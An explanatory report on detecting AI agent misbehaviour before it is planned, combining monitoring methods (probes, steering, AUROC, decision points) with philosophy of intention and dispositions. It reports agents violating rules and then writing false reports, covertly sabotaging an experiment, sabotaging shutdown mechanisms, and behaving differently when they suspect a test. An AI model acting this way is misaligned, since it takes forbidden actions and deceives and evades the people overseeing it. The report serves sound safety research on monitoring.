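# Can a model's future misbehaviour be detected before any plan to misbehave exists?

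## The question and the terms needed to ask it

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, open files and send messages on a user's behalf. Agents sometimes misbehave, meaning they do something their developer or user has forbidden or would forbid. Companies and researchers build monitors to catch this early, and some monitors search inside the model for a plan to do harm. This can work only if a plan exists. If harmful acts often happen without one, a monitor has to look for something else, perhaps at a different time.

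Suppose an employee at a software company asks an AI agent to export the customer table to a file for an outside partner. The agent finds the table and the export command, then opens the policy page for that data, which forbids any export without the owner's approval. Two steps later, the agent runs the export. It then tells the employee that the policy did not permit the export and that it did not go ahead. When could anyone first have known that the agent would do this?

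The case is invented, but similar ones have occurred in tests. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, gave agents simulated office tasks, including data exports. In one run, the model Muse-Glimmer had to bring a cloud bill below $5,000 a month. It read that another team had reserved a cluster of machines and that nobody was allowed to stop it. It stopped the cluster twice anyway, then asked for permission and was refused. It then wrote a report as if the shutdown had not happened. Commercial models have shown similar behaviour. OpenAI dropped a planned release in September 2026 after the model overstepped its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*.

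This report uses the word "misbehaviour" because it leaves the cause open. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) avoids the more common "misaligned behaviour" because it suggests that the model has different values from people, which is only one possible explanation for the misbehaviour.

### From tokens to actions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this using its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. The computation runs through a stack of layers, and at each token every layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state (also "activations"). The hidden state at layer $l$ and token $t$ is written $h_{l,t}$. The computation at a later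 token can draw on hidden states at earlier ones, so whatever the model computed while reading the policy line is still available when it writes the export command.

The weights are the same whether the agent exports the table or declines. The tokens and the weights fully determine the hidden states, as Fayyazi and colleagues point out. So a plan that forms during a run must be in the hidden states, the text, or both.

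Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can still end differently because of sampling. The program that runs the model picks the next token at random according to the probabilities the model computes, appends it to the text, and repeats. Suppose that after the policy line the model gives probability 0.6 to the token that begins a request for approval and 0.4 to the token that begins the export command. Out of a hundred runs from that point, about forty will start the export.

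Small chance differences in a model's wording can also shift the odds. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, repeatedly sampled answers to a prompt from a test of whether models refuse improper requests. One model had a 70% chance of complying if its first sentence began "Okay, so I need to", and 40% if it began "Alright, so I need to". It would be odd to call the choice between those openings a decision to comply.

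Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It consists of sampled tokens, like the rest of the model's output, and becomes input for the tokens that follow, so it can change the outcome as well as describe it. It can also fail to restrain the model. For example, Muse-Glimmer wrote in its reasoning that stopping the cluster required permission, then issued the stop command in the same step.

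An agent runs this machinery in a loop. At each step the model reads its context, which holds the instructions, the task and the history of the run, and writes a response that may contain a command. An ordinary program carries out the command and adds the result, called the observation, to the context. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a series of triples $(c_s, r_s, o_s)$, where $c_s$ is the context, $r_s$ the response and $o_s$ the observation at step $s$. In the export case, the policy line arrives as an observation, the export is a response two steps later, and the false report is the last response.

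### Reading hidden states and changing them

Nobody can read a plan off a list of several thousand numbers by eye. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from hidden states. They collect hidden states from many runs and label each one with the fact of interest, for instance whether the run ended in a forbidden export. Then they fit a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score

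$$w \cdot h + b$$

comes out high for "yes" and low for "no". The test is whether the score still separates the two on runs that played no part in the fitting.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses in detail a clear example from the board game Othello. A network learned to predict moves from game transcripts that listed only the moves, yet probes could recover the state of the board from its hidden states. Similar probes failed on a network with random weights, so the information came from what the first network had learned.

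A network can contain information that it doesn't use. For that reason, *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), which uses probes to anticipate when an agent will need its memory, describes its claims as predictive, not causal. Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing its hidden states and watching the output. In the Othello work, they edited a hidden state until the probe decoded a different board from it. The predicted moves shifted to ones that were legal on the altered board, even though the transcript was unchanged.

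Steering applies the same idea to behaviour. While the model runs, researchers add a fixed direction $v_l$ to its hidden states:

$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} + \alpha v_l$$

Li and colleagues compute the direction by subtracting the average hidden state of deceptive runs from that of honest runs. Adding this direction pushes the model towards whatever distinguished the honest runs, and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. A strong push can damage the text. For example, one steered report in *The Agent Knew* disclosed a forbidden action in partly garbled sentences.

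### Scoring a detector

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

Five runs are enough to compute an AUROC by hand. In two of them, the agent went on to export the table against the rule, and a detector had scored these runs 0.9 and 0.4 beforehand. In the other three it did not, and their scores were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one violating run and one clean run. The 0.9 is higher than all three clean scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The violating run therefore has the higher score in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets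 1.0.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm. An alarm needs a threshold, and a threshold of 0.5 would catch one of the two violations here and raise a false alarm on one of the three clean runs. The problem is worse when violations are rare. If one run in a hundred contains a violation, a detector that catches 90% of violations and fires on 10% of clean runs will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones over a thousand runs.

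The choice of negative cases also matters. A detector that only recognises export commands would score very well against runs that contain no export, but no better than chance against permitted exports. Fayyazi and colleagues address this by building each task in two versions that differ in a single fact, such as a policy line, so that the same command is a violation in one version and routine work in the other.

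### Four moments at which to look

After training, and before any such task has come up, only the weights exist, with no request, no policy line, and no hidden state about either. At this stage, one can study the model's disposition, its standing tendency to act in a certain way if a certain situation arises. A model may have a disposition without ever showing it. Developers look for unwelcome dispositions by staging situations in advance. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment.

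Then the task arrives and the agent reads the policy line, but for a while it makes no decision. Its hidden states now carry both the request and the rule. The trigger, meaning the feature of the situation that turns a disposition into an action, may also be present, for example as a deadline in the employee's message. Reading the line changes what a monitor can achieve. Fayyazi and colleagues prove that before the decisive fact appears, no monitor can do better than chance at telling the forbidden version of a task from the permitted one. Until then, the text the agent has seen follows the same distribution in both versions, and so do the hidden states and anything a monitor could compute from them. Even someone who knew that the model tends to ignore export rules could not know that a rule was about to appear.

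The next period runs from the decision to the act. It begins at the decision point, the step after which the model's eventual action hardly varies when researchers resample the rest of the run. To find this point, they cut the run off after each sentence, let the model finish it several times (ten in the work of Kortukov and colleagues), and count the outcomes. If the number of completions in which the model exports goes 4, 5, 3, 10, 10, 10 out of ten, the decision point is the fourth sentence. For lies, *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) often places the decision point around the final third of the written reasoning, which leaves a little time to intervene.

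The case contains two acts, the export of the file and the false report about it. Once both are over, a monitor can catch the lie by comparing the report with the log of commands, but by then the partner has the file. Between the export and the report, the data is already gone, but the model may not yet have decided whether to lie.

"Before any plan exists" covers the time before the task comes up and the time when the agent has read the rule but not yet decided anything. In published claims to detect misbehaviour "before" it happens, the word often has a looser meaning. Li and colleagues, for example, take hidden states from before the first step at which the agent's output reveals whether the run will turn out honest or deceptive. A model could have decided to deceive some steps earlier without revealing this in its output, so those hidden states may come from before or after the decision.

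### Two pictures of how the act comes about

One possibility is that the agent has a stored plan before the export. A plan here is a state that represents a future action the agent has settled on and that shapes what the agent does before that action. If the agent had such a plan, it should affect earlier steps. For example, the agent might prepare the partner's folder, or avoid asking for an approval that the owner could refuse. The agent need not mention any of this in its written reasoning. Latent planning is planning that takes place only in hidden states. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, as reported by Kortukov and colleagues, the internal representation must help cause both a later token and the text that prepares for it.

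On the other picture, nothing inside the model represents the export until the export is under way. The model has a disposition, the situation triggers it, and sampling determines the act at that moment. A philosopher might say that any intention is present only in the acting. The situation can still make one act more likely before the model begins to reason, but this is far short of a plan. In a task with four possible moves, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that the move eventually made had an average probability of 0.34 given the prompt alone, compared with 0.25 if all four were equally likely. Järviniemi and colleagues take a similar approach, treating a model as a bundle of latent propensities, which they infer by varying features of the situation and recording how often the behaviour follows.

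The two pictures require different monitors. If a plan comes first, a good enough reader of hidden states could detect it as it forms, perhaps many steps before the act, and finding no plan would be some reassurance. If the act comes straight from a disposition, even a flawless reader would find nothing until the command appears, because there is no plan to read. The remaining options are to test the model's tendencies in advance, watch for situations that trigger them, and check each action before it runs. An early warning would then be a probability, such as "This model, faced with this rule and this deadline, exports in four runs out of ten". That forecast is useful even though it involves no plan. Whether anyone can predict an act, whether a plan for it exists, and whether the model has a tendency towards it are separate questions.

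The same model might well choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, then export a forbidden table in its next task without any stored plan to do so. When Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt, the share of prompts that led to more than one behaviour ranged from 23% to 88%, depending on the model and the test. On the remaining prompts, all ten answers showed the same behaviour, and they take the model to have effectively decided before it began to reason. That agreement could come from a plan that forms as the model reads the prompt, or from a disposition so strong that sampling doesn't change the behaviour.

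## What philosophers of action count as an intention

It is hard to tell whether a model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten decided on it beforehand, partly because it is unclear what would count as deciding. Philosophers of action have debated what deciding is for people, mostly in terms of intention. They disagree on whether an intention has to exist before the act that carries it out.

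### Three uses of one word

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins with three uses of the word. An employee may intend to send a partner company a file by Friday, which is an intention for the future. The employee may also open a database with the intention of finding the customer table, or press a key intentionally rather than brush against it. The word seems to keep the same meaning in all three uses, unlike "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task for a theory of intention is to explain what unites the three uses. Some philosophers start from a mental state of intending and use it to explain intentional action. Others start from the action and don't need a prior mental state.

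An intention also differs from a prediction, even when the words are identical. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) illustrates this with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam." A student who explains it by pointing to earlier failures in the class is giving evidence for a prediction. A student who explains that failing would annoy their parents has announced an intention. Anscombe imagines a man with a shopping list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, he has bought the wrong thing, but if the detective's list doesn't match, the detective has written the wrong thing. A monitor that correctly forecasts an export has produced the equivalent of the detective's list, which doesn't establish whether the agent had anything like the shopper's.

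### A want and a belief, or something more

In a 1963 essay, the American philosopher Donald Davidson tried to explain intentional action without a state of intending. On his account, an employee presses "send" intentionally because the employee wants the partner to have the file and believes that pressing "send" will get it there. Davidson called such a pair a primary reason. Saying that the employee acted "with the intention of" delivering the file describes the same act again in terms of its reason, without naming a further state of mind. If Davidson is right, someone searching a model's hidden states for an intention could find at most something that works like a want and something that works like a belief.

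Davidson gave up this view because people can intend something and do nothing about it. His example of such "pure intending" is someone who intends to build a squirrel house without ever having deliberated about it, and who never builds one or takes any step towards it (Davidson, 1978). There is no act to redescribe, so the intention must be something in its own right. Speaks (2009), in *Davidson on pure intending*, points out that the argument has a familiar form: if one thing can occur without another, the first can't be analysed in terms of the second.

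Davidson then argued that if someone can be in this state without acting, there is no reason to deny that people are also in it when they do go on to act. Almost every act takes time, and early on, most of it is still in the future. By the same reasoning, an agent that has written the first token of a twenty-token export command still has nineteen to write. Whether the network already represents those nineteen is a question about latent planning.

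Davidson held that to intend an act is to judge it desirable all-out, whereas to merely want it is to find it desirable only in some respect. He rejected the idea that an intention is a belief that one will act. A typist who presses hard to make ten carbon copies may doubt that all ten will come out and still be trying to make ten. Intending to act and believing that one will also rest on different reasons. In an example from Speaks, someone intends to get up early because they have a seminar to prepare, but believes they will because their alarm clock is reliable.

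The judgement theory has trouble with ties, because judging an option's merits is different from settling on it. Someone faced with two identical bales of hay can pick the left one without judging it better than the right. If an intention is instead only a judgement that the act is no worse than the alternatives, then someone could intend to take each bale while knowing that they can't have both.

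### Intentions as parts of plans

Settling what to do is central to the theory of the American philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as parts of plans. People usually leave these plans partial and fill them in as the time to act approaches.

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives the example of his plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He then has to decide how to get from the hotel to the airport. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but his plan to meet an old friend that afternoon rules it out. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. Suppose he chooses a cab at six. When he sees that it is six, he will normally take one, and he won't reconsider whether to fly on Sunday.

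Wants don't reliably do any of this. Someone can rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today, even knowing that there is time for only one. Intending to do both would be irrational, because the two intentions could not belong to one workable plan.

An intention is a commitment because a person who has formed one resists reconsidering it. Someone on the way to a play may find that the tickets cost more than expected, or learn of a string quartet concert the same evening. They may still go to the play, even if they would have picked the concert when choosing from scratch. Bratman thinks this is often reasonable, since reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements.

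On his account, people need such states because deliberation is slow and because they have to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. A language model agent may need them less, because it rereads its context at every step and could in principle choose afresh each time. But a long task with many steps that depend on each other would still go better with a plan.

Each role that Bratman gives to intentions suggests something to look for in an agent that may be about to export a forbidden table.

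If the agent has settled on exporting, the run should have a decision point, though a strong disposition could produce one too.

Resistance to reconsideration allows a sharper test. Researchers could take one copy of the agent several steps into the run and give a second copy the same facts in a fresh context, without the first copy's earlier steps. They could then tell both copies that the owner of the data is online and usually replies within minutes. If the first copy exports the data anyway and the second asks for approval, something in the first copy's history is making it persist. This could be a hidden state or a sentence in the chain of thought, such as "I'll export the table now". It could also be just a tendency to continue in the manner of the earlier text.

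An agent that intends the export should also look for ways to carry it out. Researchers could test this by disabling the export command and seeing whether the agent copies the rows by hand. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, treats the absence of such a search as a sign that someone expects an effect without intending it. A marathon runner expects the race to wear down his sneakers, but he doesn't look for ways to wear them down or guide his running by their condition.

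An agent that intends to do something should stop considering options incompatible with doing it. For example, an agent that intends to export might not ask for approval, even though it routinely asks in similar tasks where nothing is at stake.

Researchers could use steering to test whether a candidate state controls the act. If they remove the state some steps before the export, and the preparations and the export both stop while the agent otherwise works normally, the state was functioning as a plan.

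Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* puts the roles Bratman assigns to intention into formal logic, including the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. It was meant partly as a specification for artificial agents. An engineer can look up what a program intends if the program stores its goals and commitments as explicit entries. Nobody writes such entries into a language model, so researchers have to look for states that play those roles.

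### Acting without a plan

An act can be intentional without carrying out an earlier intention. People wave an arm or answer a greeting intentionally without having planned to, and McDowell (2011) observes that one can act intentionally on the spur of the moment.

The philosopher John Searle distinguished prior intentions from intentions in action. An intention in action is an intention to be doing something now, and it can exist without a prior intention. Proust (2012), in *Action*, describes this distinction as part of a theory on which unplanned acts share some of the structure of planned ones. An intention in action can still cause the act. Some philosophers treat it as a sustaining cause, which operates for as long as the act lasts, just as a finger on a doorbell keeps it ringing. If a model's harmful acts involve no prior intention, the intention appears only as the model writes the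 harmful command.

Searle also assumed that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do that very thing. Bratman argues against this with the example of an ambidextrous person who plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target, and there is a reward for hitting either one. The player knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. The player hits target 1 through skill, in the way they were trying to, and so hits it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit target 1, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit target 2, and held two intentions that could not both succeed. That would be irrational, yet playing both games is a sensible strategy. Bratman concludes that the player intended something, perhaps to try for each target, but did not intend to hit target 1. Critics such as Hugh McCann reply that this posits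 too many intention-like states, and that it is better to accept that intentions can sometimes reasonably conflict.

If someone unexpectedly throws you a ball and you reach up and catch it, the catch is intentional, unlike a blink. Bratman leaves open whether you had any intention at all.

The ball would not be a problem for Anscombe. For her, an act is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's own reason. The question doesn't apply if the agent was unaware of the act, but it still applies if the answer is "for no particular reason", so idle acts such as doodling can count. She denies that "intentional" refers to an extra feature accompanying the act, and she thinks it a mistake to identify the real intention with some inner event that sets the body moving.

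The American philosopher Michael Thompson developed this into a view about intentions for the future. On his view, someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, even if they have made almost no progress. English usage gives this some support, since "She is visiting the zoo next Thursday" can be true today, before she has taken any visible step. Someone can also be on the way to doing something they never finish, as when a person is crossing the road and a car hits them at the kerb.

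There are objections to the view that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it. Buying flour and eggs looks like preparing to bake a cake, not baking one. Someone who intends to blink at three o'clock tomorrow has nothing to do until then. Someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route may have already taken a wrong turn, and it is hard to say that they are on the way to taking the shortest route when that has become impossible. It is also unclear what act a person is on the way to performing if they intend *not* to be hit by a car.

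On Thompson's view, the intention in the export case formed when the export began. The agent found the customer table before it read the policy. If it was already exporting at that point, it had begun the act before it knew the act was forbidden.

### The man at the pump

A man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house. He discovers that someone has poisoned the water, but he goes on pumping. He intends to pump water, doesn't want to hurt anyone, and would be just as content if the water were clean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the people in the house intentionally, although he never intended to poison them.

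The case comes from Anscombe, who treats it differently. She holds that if the man says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, his answer falls outside the range of answers by which she defined intentional action. So the two sides disagree about whether the poisoning is intentional, but neither needs to suppose that poisoning was his aim.

Bratman explains why people are inclined to call the poisoning intentional. They use the word partly to decide whom to hold responsible, and people are responsible for harm they foresaw even if they didn't desire it. He accepts this use of the word for acts, but not for states of mind. If the pumping man had an intention to poison, we would expect him to look for another method if the pump broke, and he wouldn't.

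The agent that stopped another team's reserved cluster to bring down a bill may be in a similar position. Stopping the cluster was its means of reducing the bill, but any harm to the other team contributed nothing to that goal. Even an excellent monitor might find nothing if it searched for an aim of harming the other team. In the pumping case, an ordinary intention to do the job and the knowledge that the water is poisoned are still there to find before the harm is done.

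### A definition for machines

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention *with which* an agent acts in a way that researchers can apply to AI systems. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

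In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob and the garage 4. Burning the garage then brings him 10 − 4 = 6, while leaving it alone brings 0. If Bob were guaranteed the insurance payment whatever he did, leaving the garage alone would bring 10, which is at least as good as 6, so he intended to get the insurance. If instead Alice's car were certain to be destroyed whatever he did, leaving the garage alone would still bring 0, which is worse than 6, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

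The general condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi}|W}\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and $\hat{\pi}$ is an alternative policy. $U$ is what the agent values. The right-hand side is the expected value of the alternative when the outcomes in the set $Y$ are held at the values that $\pi$ would have given them, in the circumstances $W$. For the insurance the condition is 6 ≤ 10, which is true, and for the car it is 6 ≤ 0, which is false.

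A further clause requires that no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the condition. Without it, the car could count as intended along with the insurance, since guaranteeing both also makes 10. The use of sets allows for mixed motives. Someone may give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, when none of these alone would have been enough. The circumstances $W$ exclude outcomes that come about by luck. A recommendation algorithm that aims to keep people watching doesn't intentionally cause a user to "watch" by falling asleep with the app on, because the user would have done so whatever it recommended.

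The means an agent uses to reach its goal count as intended, but the side effects it foresees do not. A coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off does so intentionally, because it wouldn't need to resist if it were sure to stay on. By this test, the man at the pump intends to be paid but does not intend to poison anyone. Ward and colleagues note that the law has a separate notion of indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain.

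The definition doesn't require a state that exists before the act. It compares what the agent does with what would have been just as good, so a standing disposition to export whenever this completes the task could satisfy it without a stored plan. The formal treatment covers only a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

An AI system's values and beliefs are hard to read off, so researchers also test for intention through behaviour. They secure the outcome in advance and see whether the system changes what it does. One agent was trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers placed the coin in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, did change course.

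Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It gave hints, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead.

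In a third, awkward result, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Or it may have recognised them, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The added sentence was supposed to change only whether the user already knew how to make C-4, but it also changed how the model read the whole request.

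The behavioural version provably agrees with the original one if a system meets two conditions. The system must always pick its best option, whatever researchers change, and it must depart from its usual policy only when that is strictly better. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close to meeting these conditions, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet them.

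In the export case, researchers could tell the agent that the partner already has the file. If the agent then doesn't export it, the purpose of exporting was probably to get the file to the partner. The result would not show whether the agent settled on exporting before it acted or, if it did, when.

### Whether language models have intentions at all

Many researchers avoid the word "intention". Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, has warned against saying that language models believe, know or intend things, because these words bring in assumptions that hold for people. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues defined lying by language models without reference to an intention to deceive, saying that such an intention is not clearly defined for these models. Others write that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing something. Ward and colleagues reply that this leaves unclear what "as if" means,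 and that a definition with a behavioural test would let researchers use the word "intention" precisely.

Interpretationists, whose view the American philosopher Daniel Dennett did most to develop, go further. They hold that having an intention just *is* behaving in ways that are best explained and predicted by attributing that intention. If we can predict what an agent will do across many changes of situation by assuming it is trying to deliver the file, and no simpler description predicts this as well, then on their view the agent intends to deliver the file. Nothing more has to be true of its internal workings. One point in favour of this view is that people attribute intentions to each other in much the same way. Anscombe argued that an inquiry into someone's intentions should look first at what they do.

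Speaks doubts that such an argument can show what intentions are. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons don't depend on the blips. Similarly, behaviour might be evidence for an inner state that could exist without it. A behavioural definition may also count too many systems as having intentions. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may ascribe intent to any system that adapts to changes, although they think the ascription is more apt the better the system fits the model of a rational agent.

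Two agents could behave identically in every test even though one forms a plan early in each run and the other responds afresh at each step. An interpretationist would credit both with the same intention. So even if we knew whether models have intentions, we still wouldn't know whether a particular act was planned.

None of the accounts below requires an earlier intention for every intentional act. Bratman's comes closest to requiring one, but only for acts that the agent planned.

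| Account | Must an intention exist before the act? | What would be evidence of it in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's early view | No. A want and a belief explain the act, and there is no separate state of intending. | The act changes when researchers change what the model pursues or what it takes to be true. |
| Davidson's later view | It can, as in pure intending. In a brief act, the judgement may be the act itself. | An overall verdict in favour of the act, even in runs where no step follows. |
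| Bratman's planning theory | Yes for planned acts, no for spontaneous ones. | The model keeps to its course against new considerations, looks for means and drops incompatible options. |
| Searle's intention in action | No. The intention may begin with the act. | A state that guides the command while the model writes it. |
| Anscombe's "Why?" question | No. Idle acts can be intentional. | The act fits a reason that the agent could give for it, or the agent knew what it was doing and had no particular reason. |
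| Thompson's view | The intention is the act already in progress, however little of it has happened. | Earlier steps that make sense only as parts of the act. |
| Ward and colleagues' definition | No. | The model acts differently once the outcome is guaranteed. |
| Interpretationism | No. | Attributing the intention predicts behaviour across many situations better than any simpler description. |

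## Dispositions: tendencies that exist before any plan

An agent may export a forbidden table without having intended to beforehand, and still have been far more likely to do it than another agent given the same task. That difference in disposition existed before either agent received the task.

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. The obvious explanation is that it would break if struck. Philosophers call the general version of this explanation the simple conditional analysis. It holds that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to certain circumstances if and only if it would respond that way if those circumstances arose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed it.

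The analysis has well-known counterexamples, called finks, masks and mimics, and in each of them a test for the disposition gives the wrong result. If the analysis were right, testing an AI model for a disposition would be straightforward in principle. To learn whether an agent is disposed to export a table against a rule when it faces a deadline, a tester would give it the rule and the deadline and see what it did.

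### Finks, masks and mimics

A live wire protected by a fast circuit breaker is disposed to electrocute anyone who touches it. But a touch would trip the breaker, which would cut the current before it could kill, so the wire would lose the disposition before showing it. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis uses this example to defend an argument by C. B. Martin, and calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. Martin also described the reverse case, a device that makes a dead wire live whenever something touches it. A test of that wire would show a tendency to electrocute, even though the wire had no such tendency before the test.

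The nearest thing in a language model is a tendency to misbehave that disappears when the model recognises a test. There is some evidence that tests alter behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the most capable models they studied acted slightly differently when told to reason inside a text tag common in alignment tests. But models don't always behave well when they recognise a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put agents in a simulated AI laboratory where they could secretly interfere with an experiment they objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, and it covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12. It also did so in 4 of the 8 runs where it didn't mention a test.

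A model that recognises a test still has its disposition, because its weights haven't changed. A true fink would have to change the model itself. A chat service that sent any suspicious-looking request to a different, safer model would come close, because testers would be measuring the safer model.

A mask leaves a disposition in place but stops it from having its usual effect. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but it won't break if someone drops the box. A sentence in the prompt can mask a model's disposition in the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues varied twelve features of the situations they gave to models, and an instruction not to act in ways people would disapprove of had one of the largest effects. The instruction doesn't change the weights, so if a customer deletes it while rewriting the prompt, the disposition can have its usual effect again.

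A mimic is behaviour that looks like the result of a disposition but has another cause. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates styrofoam is within earshot. If the dish were struck, this person would come and tear it apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

One of the tests that Järviniemi and colleagues ran shows how innocent behaviour can be counted as misbehaviour. An employee asks an AI assistant to send an email opposing an urgent decision about buying computer chips, and the test counts failure to send it as misbehaviour. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost never failed to send it when their goals agreed with the employee's. They failed far more often when the goals conflicted, but the transcripts show that they had often stopped to ask the employee for clarification. This could be caution,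 but the test counts it the same way as defiance. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on finding the causes of worrying behaviour, points out that a concerning action can come from mere confusion.

Whether something is a mimic can depend on how one describes the disposition. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models.

In shutdown experiments, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a mechanism that would have shut them down before they finished a simple task. Other researchers' results suggest that the models were trying to complete the task under unclear instructions, although the sabotage looks like self-preservation. When the prompt stated plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. The models also complied when told to shut down after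 finishing.

A critic can answer that almost any goal gives a model a reason to avoid being switched off, and that the clearer instruction only hid this tendency without removing it. Both sides can be right. These models did tend to resist a shutdown that would interrupt a task, but the experiments give little evidence that they tend to resist shutdown for its own sake.

### Repairing the analysis

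Some philosophers keep the simple analysis and make the circumstances more specific. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, not whenever it is struck. But it is hard to list everything that has to be absent. If the list ends with "and under otherwise normal conditions", the claim may become trivially true, because any case in which the glass doesn't break can be called abnormal. A developer who says that a model follows the rules under normal conditions runs the same risk.

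Under Lewis's own repair, a glass is fragile, roughly, if it has some internal property that would combine with a strike to break it, provided the glass kept that property for long enough. This deals with finks, because the definition covers only cases where the property stays. It has more trouble with masks, since the packed glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) concludes that no account based on conditionals handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

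Another proposal, from the philosophers Manley and Wasserman, treats dispositions as a matter of degree. A glass is fragile if it would break in a large enough proportion of the possible cases in which something strikes it. A few odd cases, such as a glass protected by packing material or a styrofoam cup that someone tears apart whenever it is struck, have little effect on whether the object counts as fragile. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of the cases. This approach suits language models because they often respond to the same prompt in different ways.

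### Where the disposition is and where the plan is

When a fragile glass is struck, it breaks partly because of some property it has, presumably something about how its molecules hold together. Lewis calls this property a causal basis of the glass's fragility. In a language model, his definition points to the weights, which together with the prompt fix the probability of each next token. The weights can be a basis even though sampling involves chance, because on a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, the basis of a probabilistic disposition only has to fix the chance of the outcome.

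It is more useful to know which weights produce a tendency, and how, than to know only that it lies in the weights. Two models might both tend to hide failures but for different internal reasons, just as some things are fragile because their atomic structure is irregular and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. A detector built for one model might then not work on the other.

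A plan, by contrast, lasts only as long as the run whose hidden states or text contain it. When someone starts a second run from the original prompt, the disposition is present from the first token, but any plan has to form again unless the agent wrote it to a file and reads that file in the new run.

A goal, by contrast, is an outcome that an agent's actions keep tending towards as circumstances change, so that if one route is blocked the agent tries another. In the export case, the agent might have the goal the employee gave it, which is to get the file to the partner. Training might also have disposed it to break rules that stand in the way of a task. It could have both the goal and the disposition without having planned the export.

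A system can have a disposition without having a goal. For example, it might favour red objects over blue ones without trying to bring anything about. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates the systematic part of models' errors from the part that varies haphazardly. Haphazard errors are poor evidence of a goal. Systematic errors are more consistent with one, but a fixed preference for red would also produce them.

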